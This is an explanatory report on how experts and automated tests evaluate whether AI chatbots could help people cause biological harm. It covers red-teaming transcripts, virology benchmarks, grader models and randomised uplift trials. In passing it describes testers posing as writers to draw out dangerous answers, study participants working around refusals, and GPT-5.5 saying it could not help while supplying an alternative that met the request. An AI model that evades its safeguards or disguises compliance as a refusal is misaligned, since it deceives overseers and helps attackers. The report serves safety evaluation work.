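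Some specialists AI companies had enlisted to test their products gave the newspaper more than a dozen chatbot conversations. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI, supplied chats with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. He usually played a version of himself but sometimes posed as a crime writer or an ethicist. Another scientist, who asked not to be named, had obtained 8,000 words of instructions for making a virus from one of Google's tools. He said the instructions contained mistakes but could still have helped someone significantly.

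OpenAI, Anthropic and Google replied that the chats did not give enough detail for someone to cause harm. Google said its biologists had found that the Gemini chats, which came from an earlier model, contained publicly available information and were not harmful. OpenAI said that one of Esvelt's ChatGPT examples did not "meaningfully increase" anyone's ability to do real harm. Claude had described a rodent toxin that Esvelt thought a biologist could easily adapt for use against people. Sanderford disputed this, distinguishing between plausible-sounding text and what a person would need to act.

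The two sides in the article disagree about the baseline, meaning what a malicious person could have done without the chatbots, though nobody disputes what the chatbots wrote. In its reply, Google takes everything on the internet as the baseline, and by that standard a model that repeats public facts adds nothing. The specialists have in mind a person who has not found those facts, does not know which ones matter, or cannot put them together.

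A model can help someone cause harm even if every fact it supplies is public. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that causing harm often requires stringing together many pieces of accurate information. Suppose a plan depends on five facts from five public web pages, and a person does not know that he needs the third. A model that supplies all five in the right order helps him, though it does little for an expert who already knows them.

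The newspaper showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security called some of the proposed strategies for spreading infection "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine a plan, because turning a virus into a weapon is a major problem even for experienced actors. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist, doubted that an amateur could build a virus but worried about experienced actors using AI. An evaluator's judgment of the risk therefore depends partly on which kind of attacker they have in mind.

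The same disagreement arose in a real case. In August 2025, police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a physician and accused him of trying to extract the poison ricin for a terrorist attack. A lead investigator said the physician had consulted ChatGPT and Google's AI-powered search. OpenAI replied that, judging by public reports, the information he sought was already available online. Even a complete record of his chats would not show what he would have managed with an ordinary search engine. In its 2023 post, Anthropic called for repeated experiments comparing how much a model and a search engine would each speed up someone trying to do harm.

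### What red-teaming can and cannot establish

A single transcript can show that a model can produce an answer a specialist considers dangerous, which is often enough to justify a closer look. It does not show that the answer would work, and Anthropic acknowledged that it could not test Mythos 5's biological designs in the real world before launch.

A transcript also does not show how often the model gives such an answer. The specialists in the New York Times article chose which conversations to share, and the article does not report how many others ended in a refusal or useless advice. If a model gave ten alarming answers, it would matter a great deal whether they came from 20 attempts or 20,000.

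Finding nothing is harder to interpret. Suppose testers ask 60 independent, comparable questions and get no dangerous answer. If the model's true rate of dangerous answers is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)^60. Setting that chance equal to 0.05 gives:

(1 − p)^60 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.049

The testers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below about 5 per cent. By a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, the upper limit on the rate is about 3/n after n trials without a single event. Lowering the limit to 0.1 per cent would require about 3,000 clean answers, which would take a specialist 500 hours at ten minutes each.

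A rate just under 5 per cent could still be dangerous, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 5 per cent chance of success, someone who made 50 attempts would have about a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI accounts for this in one of its automated jailbreak tests of Astra by counting the model as safe only if it withstands every attack in a series.

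The rule of three also assumes a random sample, which red-teaming does not provide, because each question a specialist asks usually follows from the one before. If 60 questions come from 12 conversations, and the five questions in each conversation tend to succeed or fail together, the testers have closer to 12 independent trials. The upper limit then rises from 5 per cent to about 22 per cent.

Adaptive questioning can also provide more reassurance than the formula suggests. A skilled tester targets the areas where she expects the model to be weakest, so her failure may be more reassuring than 60 failures with randomly chosen questions. A tester who spends a week on one bad idea learns much less. The number of questions does not distinguish between these testers, and neither has sampled the requests that future attackers will make.

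### Why different testers get different results

Red-teaming results are hard to reproduce because they depend on who asks the questions and what instructions they are given. In 2025, Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk* described expert red-teamers' conclusions about Claude 3.7 Sonnet as mixed. Some saw improvements in its knowledge of certain aspects of weaponization.

The specialists who tested Mythos 5 also found that it gave inconsistent estimates of the same quantity in separate sessions, so even the same specialist might reach a different conclusion if she repeated her work. They found that the model gave more help to people who knew more science and were more skilled at using AI models. Anthropic wrote that the model's abilities "rapidly diminished" when users guided it poorly. An expert can therefore overestimate how much a model would help a novice, while a virologist who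 is new to chatbots may underestimate how much it would help someone who is good at using them.

Differences between testers make it difficult to compare models. If one team finds ten problems in an old model and another finds twenty in its successor, the new model may be more dangerous, or the second team may be better at finding problems. Using the same people for both helps, but they will have learned from testing the first model. The problem may also grow as models improve. Ahmad and colleagues expect that testers will need more knowledge to judge the answers and more effort to get past the safeguards.

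One way to estimate how much a team has missed is to have two teams test the same model separately. If one finds 12 problems, the other finds 10, and 4 appear on both lists, the second team has found a third of the first team's problems. If it also found a third of all the problems, the total would be about 30, and the two teams together have found 18 of them. This calculation assumes that the teams worked independently and that every problem was equally easy to find. In practice, both teams will tend to find the obvious problems, so the true total is probably higher.

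## Tests written by specialists and graded by software

Two red teams can reach different conclusions about a model because they asked it different questions. A fixed test avoids this by giving every model the same questions and using software to score the answers by the same rule. Specialists do most of their work in advance, writing the questions and deciding which answers are correct. A developer can then run the test on each new model without consulting them again.

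### How virologists built a test

A widely used example is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). SecureBio, the non-profit that tested GPT-6 Astra, built it to measure how well a model can help with practical problems in a virology laboratory. Each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and the model has to work out what went wrong or what to do next.

SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains how the organisation produced the questions. It recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience, and almost six years on average. 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question, and authors and reviewers did not know each other's identities. SecureBio also had non-experts try the questions using web searches, and removed any they could answer.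 This left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image.

The search test keeps the focus on marginal risk. Peer review helps prevent errors in the answer key, which would penalise the models that know the most.

SecureBio chose dual-use methods, which can serve both beneficial research and misuse, and left out a small amount of material it considered too hazardous. Virologists use all of these methods routinely. A high score therefore shows that a model can give expert advice on failed experiments, but not that it would help someone make a weapon.

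To interpret the models' scores, SecureBio needed a human baseline, which is the score people of a stated skill level reach on the same test. It gave each expert virologist questions matched to the areas they considered their strongest. About three dozen took part, according to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, and *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* adds that they had internet access. They averaged 22.1 per cent.

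### What a score of 22 per cent means

Specialists scored only 22 per cent on questions in their own fields, largely because the marking is strict. In the format SecureBio recommends, each question comes with a list of statements, and the test-taker must select every correct statement and no incorrect ones to get any credit. In the 2026 revision of the test, each list has four to ten statements, according to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

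Suppose a question has six statements and a virologist judges each one correctly 78 per cent of the time. If her judgments are independent, her chance of getting the whole question right is:

0.78^6 ≈ 0.23

Someone who guessed at random would succeed about once in 64 attempts, so 22 per cent is far better than chance. A model that judged 90 per cent of the statements correctly would score about 53 per cent (0.9^6 ≈ 0.53), more than twice the virologist's score, although its accuracy on individual statements would be only 12 percentage points higher. These figures are rough because real judgments are not independent, but they show why a model with double the experts' score does not necessarily have double their knowledge.

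The answer key also affects the baseline. Each answer is the consensus of a few virologists, so the experts' score partly measures how often one virologist agrees with a small group of colleagues. SecureBio concluded that individual experts were worse at identifying the consensus than it had expected, while leading models were surprisingly good at it. It suggests that the models absorbed the views of many specialists from their training data.

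A test's format can hide a difference between two models. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, report that OpenAI tested its models o1 and o3 on an early variant of the VCT with one correct choice per question. Both scored 59 per cent, which suggested that the newer model was no better at virology. When SecureBio tested them in the harder format, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35 per cent.

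Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median expert. By spring 2025, o3 outperformed 94 per cent of the experts on the questions each expert had answered. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0 per cent and beat every expert who had taken the test. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done so before. OpenAI's next flagship model, released to a limited group in June, scored about 54 per cent, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

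Hindustan Times reports a higher range, 55 to 61 per cent, for the latest models in spring 2026. It does not say who ran those tests, and a different format or set of tools could explain the difference.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have reached similar scores. Reflection AI tested 13 of them on the 107 text-only questions among the revised VCT's 279. GLM-5.2 scored highest, at 56.4 per cent, compared with 21.1 per cent for experts. These scores exclude the image questions, so they are not directly comparable with GPT-5.6 Sol's. They do show that expert-level performance on written virology problems is now available in models whose developers cannot monitor users or withdraw access.

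### Turning red-team findings into tests

Specialists can also supply test material while red-teaming. Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI uses testers' questions as seeds for a larger set of questions, and uses their judgments of the answers to decide what the model should have done.

To test the image generator DALL-E 3, OpenAI selected a small number of the problems that testers had found and had GPT-4 write more requests like the testers'. In this product, a language model turns the user's request into instructions for the image generator. OpenAI also used GPT-4 as a classifier to check whether that language model refused each forbidden request or rewrote it enough to comply with policy. OpenAI could repeat this test whenever the system changed.

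OpenAI took the same approach with GPT-4o, which can hold spoken conversations. Testers found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI used their recordings to build a test that detects when the output departs from the approved voice.

Using a model to write variations on testers' prompts does not add new kinds of attack. If testers find 20 ways to get round a safeguard and a model writes 50 variations on each, the developer has 1,000 prompts but only 20 kinds of attack. A high pass rate mainly shows that the safeguard resists those attacks and close relatives of them.

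SecureBio's BioTIER tests safeguards with 542 prompts chosen by experts, who also decided which ones a model should refuse. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66 per cent of the high-risk prompts, while the best models refuse more than 90 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 99 per cent of the safe prompts, so its safeguards rarely blocked ordinary biology requests.

### How software scores written answers

Software can score multiple-choice questions by comparing the selected letters with the key, but even this can go wrong. Reflection AI gave models an answer format whose placeholder included a dollar sign, and some models copied the sign into their answers. The scoring software would have treated those answers as missing, so the company removed the sign before scoring.

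Grading written answers requires a rubric and usually a grader model, an AI model that scores another model's answers against that rubric. For the question about storing a pH probe, a technician might write one criterion requiring a suitable salt solution and another forbidding long storage in distilled water. The grader model receives the question, the answer and these criteria, and marks whether the answer meets each one. It may not need any knowledge of probe storage beyond what the technician put in the rubric.

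SecureBio uses this method in World-Class Biology, a set of 96 questions about advanced biology that only a handful of specialists in the world could answer. Each rubric lists what an answer must and must not contain. When Reflection AI ran the test, three models graded each answer by majority vote. All three were also among the 13 models being compared, so each helped grade its own answers. The rubric limits how much this could distort the scores, but Reflection AI's description of the test gives no figure for how often the three graders agreed with biologists.

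Some written tests have no reference answers for a grader model to compare responses with. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) put 1,010 open-ended prompts about bacterial threats to an open-source model. They deliberately left out reference answers, which reduces the danger if the test leaks. Fifteen specialists therefore assessed 942 responses after the team had removed refusals and nonsense.

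The specialists included microbiologists, biodefence experts and people who understood covert operations by terrorists and states. They rated each response for accuracy, completeness, novelty, danger to the public and how likely a user was to accept it. Each specialist had 200 to 400 responses to read, so a grader model could save a lot of labour if someone wrote a reliable rubric.

Refusals are another problem for automatic scoring. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused more than half of SecureBio's molecular biology test but outperformed GPT-5.5 on the questions it answered. Counting refusals as wrong answers would have understated what Opus 4 knew. Leaving them out makes the scores hard to compare, because the two models are then scored on different sets of questions.

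A response can also include both a refusal and the help that was requested. In one planning task, GPT-5.5 wrote in every run that it could not assist, but it often then described a supposedly safer alternative that met many of the criteria for the original request. A program that counted refusals would have given it a perfect safety score on this task. SecureBio saw the same pattern in other tasks.

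### Checking a grader model against specialists

A developer can check a grader model by having a specialist independently grade a sample of the same answers. For example, the specialist and the model might each label the same 100 answers as dangerous or not dangerous.

| | Grader flags answer | Grader passes answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist flags answer | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Specialist passes answer | 5 | 85 | 90 |
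| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The two graders agree on 90 of the 100 answers, but much of that agreement could be due to chance because most answers are harmless. Two people who each flagged ten answers at random would both flag a given answer with probability 0.1 × 0.1 and both pass it with probability 0.9 × 0.9, so they would be expected to agree on 82 of the 100.

Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. It equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance:

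κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

Here the grader missed half the answers that the specialist considered dangerous. A grader that passed every answer would also agree with her 90 per cent of the time, but its kappa would be zero. Developers should therefore report the share of dangerous answers that a grader misses as well as the overall agreement.

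Even that share is uncertain in a small sample. If there are only ten dangerous answers and five are missed, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19 to 81 per cent. Narrowing the range requires more answers that the specialist considers dangerous, and if these are rare, she will have to read many harmless ones to find them.

Published figures for agreement between grader models and people are easier to find in other fields than in misuse testing, perhaps because misuse tests are often secret. In *FinResearchBench II* (2026), a test of financial reports, a panel of three grader models agreed with the majority of three experts on 90.4 per cent of 4,052 items. Kappa was 0.81, nearly twice the figure in the example above, though raw agreement was almost identical. These figures imply a chance agreement of about 50 per cent, which suggests that the yes and no answers were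 fairly evenly split. A misuse test with few dangerous answers would have a much higher chance agreement.

Agreement between two specialists is a useful standard for judging a grader. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), which used Brazilian university entrance exams, two human reviewers had a kappa of 0.82 with each other, but the grader model had 0.69 with one and 0.64 with the other. Its most common error was to give credit where the reviewers gave none. Such leniency would exaggerate a model's ability in a test of dangerous knowledge and hide failures in a test of safeguards, where credit means a safe response.

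A detailed rubric probably helps AI graders agree. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), which concerns AI-written clinical notes, reports a kappa of only 0.18 between two models grading severity without a rubric, and 0.66 between two models using a detailed clinical rubric. These were different pairs of models, so the rubric may not explain the whole improvement. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a test of AI research assistants, replacing a three-level scale with simpler yes-or-no grading also raised agreement with people by about 20 percentage points.

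Consistency is easier to achieve than accuracy. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a coding test, the same grader model scored 30 responses five times, and the average kappa between runs was 0.98. But a grader that always missed the mistake about distilled water would be just as consistent.

The final check should also use answers that played no part in developing the grader. *HelpBench* (2026), a test of privacy and security advice, compared its grader with human scores and rewrote the grader's instructions until the match stopped improving. This is a sensible way to build a grader, but agreement on those same answers would overstate how well it handles new ones. *PanCanBench* (2026), a test about pancreatic cancer, set aside 40 questions for this check, and two oncology fellows graded them independently. A misuse evaluation could do the same with two virologists.

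### When models outscore the specialists

Written biology tests, like the easy tasks NIST described, are now of little use for ruling out danger. All 13 open-weight models in Reflection AI's comparison scored at least 48 per cent on SecureBio's test of practical work with dangerous human pathogens. SecureBio reports that 31 per cent is above the median score for experts.

These tests can still measure differences between models. A model that scores 54 per cent on the VCT gets nearly half the questions wrong, so there is room for higher scores. The tests can also show that a model falls below the expert baseline or that a new version refuses more questions than the last.

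Errors in the answer key become important when scores are high. SecureBio observed a few cases in which models consistently disagreed with the experts' answers. If 5 per cent of the answers in the key were wrong, a virologist who answered every question correctly would score 95 per cent, and a model that had learned the experts' mistakes could score higher.

Specialists can sometimes judge an answer they couldn't have produced. A technician who has forgotten how to store a pH probe, for example, can check a model's recommendation against the manual. This works when there is a source to check or a calculation to repeat, but not for a prediction about how living cells will respond to an unfamiliar procedure, because a false answer may look as plausible as a true one. The specialist then has only her own judgment, which was less reliable than the model's on this kind of question in the test.

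One remedy is to compare models with teams. If the virologist who judges 78 per cent of statements correctly joined four equally good colleagues, and the five decided by majority vote, they would judge about 93 per cent correctly and score about 63 per cent on six-statement questions, even though none of them knew any more virology. This assumes that their errors are independent. Real colleagues share training and make some of the same mistakes, so they would gain less. Hindustan Times reports that the latest models perform about as well as teams of top virologists. This is arguably a fairer comparison than with one person working alone, because teams do most serious research.

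Another remedy is to settle disputes in the laboratory. The VCT covers standard methods, so researchers could run an experiment to find out whether the model or the answer key was right. But this might take weeks for a single question, and it would be irresponsible for the most dangerous work.

Test designers can also set harder tasks. The PhD-level biologists who tried World-Class Biology averaged less than 14 per cent, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68 per cent. More obscure written questions therefore challenge models only temporarily, and fewer people can write or check them.

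Tasks with a measurable result are a better solution because grading them doesn't require a specialist who is cleverer than the model. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *2025 in Review*, describe SecureBio's effort to test more than models' knowledge of biology. In one of its newer tests, a model must rebuild a published AI tool for biology using only the scientific paper that describes it. SecureBio then measures how well the copy works. GPT-5.6 Sol's versions recovered 82 per cent of the original tools' performance on average. However, this approach only works for tasks that a computer can carry out and check.

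### Speed and repetition against a narrow view

Automation allows far more testing than specialists could do by hand. Reflection AI ran 13 models three times each on four biology tests with a total of 503 questions, producing 19,617 answers. At ten minutes per answer, a specialist would need about 3,300 hours to read them. SecureBio ran the VCT at least ten times during its roughly one week of access to the pre-release GPT-5.5. Its three biologists spent about 22 hours talking with the model.

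A developer can also repeat an automated test on every version of a model. This would take little extra work and could reveal unexpected changes between, for example, the version of Mythos 5 that specialists red-teamed and the one Anthropic released.

These scores can look more precise than they are. SecureBio reports GPT-5.5's VCT score as 52.0 per cent, plus or minus 0.3. The margin appears to reflect how much the score varies when the model repeats the same 322 questions. If those questions are a sample of all the practical problems a virologist might face, the standard error is closer to 2.8 percentage points. A difference between 52 and 54 per cent would then be weak evidence that one model is more useful in the laboratory.

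The bigger objection is that even a model with a perfect score has been tested on only a small part of an attack. Ackerman and colleagues say that existing tests neglect the non-biological steps and the differences between attackers, and usually check whether an answer is right instead of whether it helps more than ordinary sources would. The VCT's web-search check partly addresses the last criticism.

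Test questions can also leak into a model's training data, in which case a high score may reflect memory instead of skill. Keeping the questions secret reduces this risk but makes it harder for outsiders to judge the test's quality.

The link between test scores and practical success is also weak. In February 2026, a randomised laboratory trial found that models gave beginners no significant advantage, even though models had been outscoring the median virologist for two years. On the VCT, novices with a model's help scored 28 per cent, about half what the latest models achieved alone. Automated tests are therefore useful for detecting changes in a model's abilities, but they give a poor estimate of how much those changes would help an attacker.

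### What developers' reports leave out

Readers can judge a score only if they know how the developer obtained it. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting automated tests of chemical and biological risk, which they developed in consultation with 23 experts. Its checklist covers the threat a test is meant to represent, the scoring method, the model version, the active safeguards, the human baseline and how the results affected the developer's conclusions. If a model graded the answers, the report should state whether anyone compared its grades with those of human graders.

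The standard concerns the quality of reporting, so a bad test can earn full marks if the developer describes it honestly. If details are too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer show them to an independent organisation and publish that organisation's statement.

Reed and colleagues applied the checklist to reports on three models released in spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available. Together, the reports at least partly satisfied 16 of 23 criteria, but the account of a single test usually satisfied far fewer. For example, OpenAI's account of one set of long written questions at least partly met only 8 of 22 applicable criteria.

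None of the three reports included an example test question. Anthropic described one private test as 33 questions on biological weapons and steps towards making them, so readers cannot tell whether the model had to recall facts or make a plan. None of the reports fully explained how the developer had tried to get the model's best performance either, so a low score might mean that the model lacked the ability or that the developer did not try hard enough to elicit it.

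Unlike the other two reports, Google's gave margins of error for its VCT result, but it left out the human baseline. Reed and colleagues added expert scores to Google's chart of six tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro outperformed the experts on three and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The comparison was imperfect because the experts had taken the harder version of the VCT.

The reports also did not state what results would have changed the company's conclusion. Without criteria set in advance, a developer can treat a low score as proof of safety and dismiss a high one as unrepresentative. Reed and colleagues accept that companies may have good reasons to weigh all the evidence together instead of following a rigid rule. They ask only that a company publish beforehand an indicative set of results that would make it more worried.

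The three reviewers had helped write the standard they used to judge the companies. All three reports predate it, so the companies had not seen it when writing the reports. The reviewers sent their assessments to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before publishing. They had the impression that reports had become more detailed over time.

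## Trials with and without the model

Specialists who have only transcripts and test scores must predict what people could do with a model, whereas an uplift trial measures it. To test the advice about the pH probe, researchers might give 100 beginners the manual and an internet connection, give another 100 the same things plus the model, and check all the probes after two months. They would assign people to the groups at random, because those who choose to use a model may already differ from those who don't.

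*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends a third condition in which the model works alone. If the model does just as well alone, the people using it may only be passing on its answers. The paper expresses uplift as the performance of people with the model divided by that of people without it. This ratio should be reported with the success rates, because a rise from 1 to 3 per cent and a rise from 30 to 90 per cent both give a ratio of 3.

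### What specialists still have to do

Even in a trial, specialists have to choose a stand-in task, make it safe, decide what counts as success and often grade the work. The largest laboratory trial so far shows how much depends on these choices. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describe how Active Site, an American non-profit, tested whether models help novices with the skills needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. ("LLM" stands for large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.)

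The participants worked with a virus that does not cause disease. The researchers also split the process into separate tasks with unrelated materials, so nobody practised a complete dangerous procedure. A board with expertise in biosecurity, virology and national security advised on the design and decided whether the results were safe to publish.

Setting the pass marks also required laboratory judgment. After the trial ended, the researchers cut the required yield of virus to a fifth of the original figure because they had given participants too little starting material to reach it. They based the new figure on what their own staff could achieve. A change this late could easily favour one group, but they made it before learning who had used a model.

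The staff who tested the samples also did not know which group each sample came from. Two couriers collected the samples and mixed those from both groups before handing them over. Hiding the groups is harder when participants submit written plans, because people with a model tend to write longer answers and a grader may guess who had help.

### Two early studies of planning

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports an exercise at RAND in which 15 teams of three played malicious actors and wrote attack plans. The main comparison involved 12 teams and four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two others each had the internet and one of two models available in summer 2023. Each team member could spend up to 80 hours on the plan over seven weeks.

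Four specialists in biology and four in security scored the plans for feasibility from 1 to 9. They first scored alone and then met for two days, where the lowest and highest scorers explained their reasons before everyone gave a final score. The researchers combined the biological and operational scores with a geometric mean, which pulls the result towards the lower of the two. For example, one plan scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations:

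√(1.25 × 4.50) ≈ 2.37

An ordinary average would have given it 2.88. The lower figure makes sense because a plan fails if its biology doesn't work, however clever the operation is.

Plans written with a model averaged 3.30, and plans written without one averaged 3.52. If models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64 per cent of the time (p = 0.64). No plan scored high enough to be satisfactory. With only 12 teams, the estimate is imprecise. The published statistics imply a margin of error of about one point either way, so the results don't rule out an improvement of roughly 0.8 points from using a model. One of the models also refused many detailed questions, so the exercise partly measured its safeguards.

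Results from three extra teams suggested that the people mattered more than the model. Two of the teams had little experience with biology or AI, and their plans came last and third from last. The third team was skilled at jailbreaking and its plan scored highest of all, at 5.24, but Mouton and colleagues attribute the score to the team's careful reading of the scientific literature. The score may be inflated, because the plan did not go through the group discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

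OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a study of 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course, all working individually. Half of each group had GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half had only the internet. Specialists at Gryphon Scientific wrote five tasks covering the stages of making a biological threat, each based on a different biological agent so that nobody could combine the answers into a usable plan. They also wrote the marking rubrics, and an expert with a doctorate in virology graded the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4.

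On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons it had made. The correction sets a higher bar for each comparison because, when there are many, at least one will probably look significant by chance. OpenAI adds that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had been the only comparison. It also notes that the correction is meant to prevent false alarms, but in a safety test, missing a danger may do far more harm than a false alarm.

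It is unclear whether the biologists gained more than the students because they knew more biology or because they had a different version of GPT-4. They used a special version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the public version and spent time trying to get around its refusals.

In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Walsh (2024) warned against treating the RAND and OpenAI findings as conclusive. The findings are now mainly of historical interest, since both studies concern models from 2023 and neither tested whether anyone could carry out a plan.

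### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found much larger gains with models from 2025. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions from six tests over two months, alternating between tasks with and without models. Another 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds and programming skills did longer tasks, usually one each. Participants could use several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

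Access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, roughly a 3.5-fold increase. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but 4.16 appears to be an odds ratio. Accuracy of 5 per cent means odds of 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying these by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or an accuracy of about 18 per cent, which is close to the reported figure.

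Novices with models did better than those without on seven of the eight sets of tasks. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored above the expert average, while those without scored 5.1 per cent. On a test about human pathogens, novices with models scored 41.3 per cent, compared with 10.4 per cent for novices without models and 31.0 per cent for experts. In molecular biology, experts still did better than novices with models.

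The exception was a virology design task, on which the two groups scored similarly. The researchers had given all participants the most important scientific paper, so a model could not help by finding it. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions.

Models often did better alone than with a novice. In molecular biology, for instance, the best model scored 49.2 per cent alone, while novices using models scored 25.3 per cent. Novices with models clearly beat the models alone on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult academic questions, but this is weak evidence of skilful teamwork because a few participants found the questions online.

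Nearly 90 per cent of participants with models showed no sign of trouble getting past the safeguards.

The results on the written tests, including the virology scores, come from only ten people. Most were on-site staff paid by the hour, and some participants in the trial had experience evaluating or prompting models. Ordinary beginners might have gained less.

### Novices in a laboratory

Active Site's trial tested whether such gains carry over to physical work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two laboratory trials from 2025, with eight and ten participants. Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks' practical experience with the main techniques. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025.

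The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Everyone had already received four hours of training in how to use models. The researchers told participants what to produce but not how, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

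The core sequence consisted of growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with models completed it (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.76).

Models seemed to help most with growing cells. In that task, 68.8 per cent of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group. The difference just missed the usual standard for significance (p = 0.059). The model group also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of these, more people in the model group than in the internet group completed the step.

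Because so few people finished the core sequence, the researchers later fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks in the trial. They estimated that access to AI models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Access could therefore lower the chance of success by about a quarter or multiply it by more than two and a half. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

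Whether the result is reassuring depends on how much uplift would be dangerous. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect a trial should be able to detect. The interval lies well below that, so by that standard the mid-2025 models look fairly safe when novices use them. The result is less reassuring for someone who worries about a doubling.

### How many people a trial needs

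The power of a trial is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. Suppose 5 per cent of people succeed without a model and 15 per cent succeed with one. To have 80 per cent power, using the usual two-sided 5 per cent standard for significance, each group needs roughly:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.05 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.85] / (0.15 − 0.05)² ≈ 137

The 1.96 comes from the standard for significance and the 0.84 from the desired power. A slightly more exact formula gives 140. The number rises steeply as the difference shrinks:

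| Success without model | Success with model | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 18.8% | 40.4% | about 70 |
| 5% | 15% | about 140 |
| 5% | 10% | about 430 |
| 6.6% | 9.2% (1.4 times as many) | about 1,600 |

Active Site had expected the success rates in the first row, so about 75 people in each group seemed enough. Specialists and experienced forecasters surveyed also far overestimated success, predicting 12 per cent without models and 27 per cent with them. Hong and colleagues calculate that, given the internet group's actual success rate of 6.6 per cent, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised success to about 12 per cent. Five people in the internet group finished, so 13 in the model group would have had to finish for the difference to be significant.

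Detecting the estimated 1.4-fold effect on the core sequence would take about 3,200 people working 156 hours each, or about half a million hours in the laboratory. Counting completed steps can detect a small effect with fewer people, because even those who fail provide some information. But a person who gets further through a procedure and still fails has not made anything, so the evaluator has to judge how much the extra progress matters.

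### Why high scores did not carry over

Low statistical power could explain part of the gap between the computer trial and the laboratory trial. If models truly raise success by 40 per cent, a trial of this size would usually fail to detect it. But that increase would still be much smaller than the gain Zhang and colleagues measured, so something else probably contributed to the gap.

The age of the models alone can't explain the difference between the two trials, because participants in the computer trial gained a great deal from models of the same generation as those in the laboratory trial. The laboratory trial's models are now more than a year old, however, which is a good reason not to apply its result to current models.

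Hong and colleagues suggest that text may be a poor way to convey tacit knowledge, such as how to keep cells free of contamination or recognise healthy ones by eye. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But growing cells, which the researchers had thought would depend heavily on tacit knowledge, was easier than expected, and more than half of the internet group managed it. Far fewer people than expected succeeded at assembling DNA, which depends partly on choosing the right pieces and reagents, and models often chose the wrong ones.

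Later work also casts doubt on tacit knowledge as the main explanation. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reexamined the participants' transcripts for SecureBio and RAND and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. This matters for future models because developers can improve their advice more easily than they can give a beginner years of practice. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further and argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so society should not rely on inexperience for protection. They base this argument on the laboratory experience of SecureBio's scientists, not on a trial.

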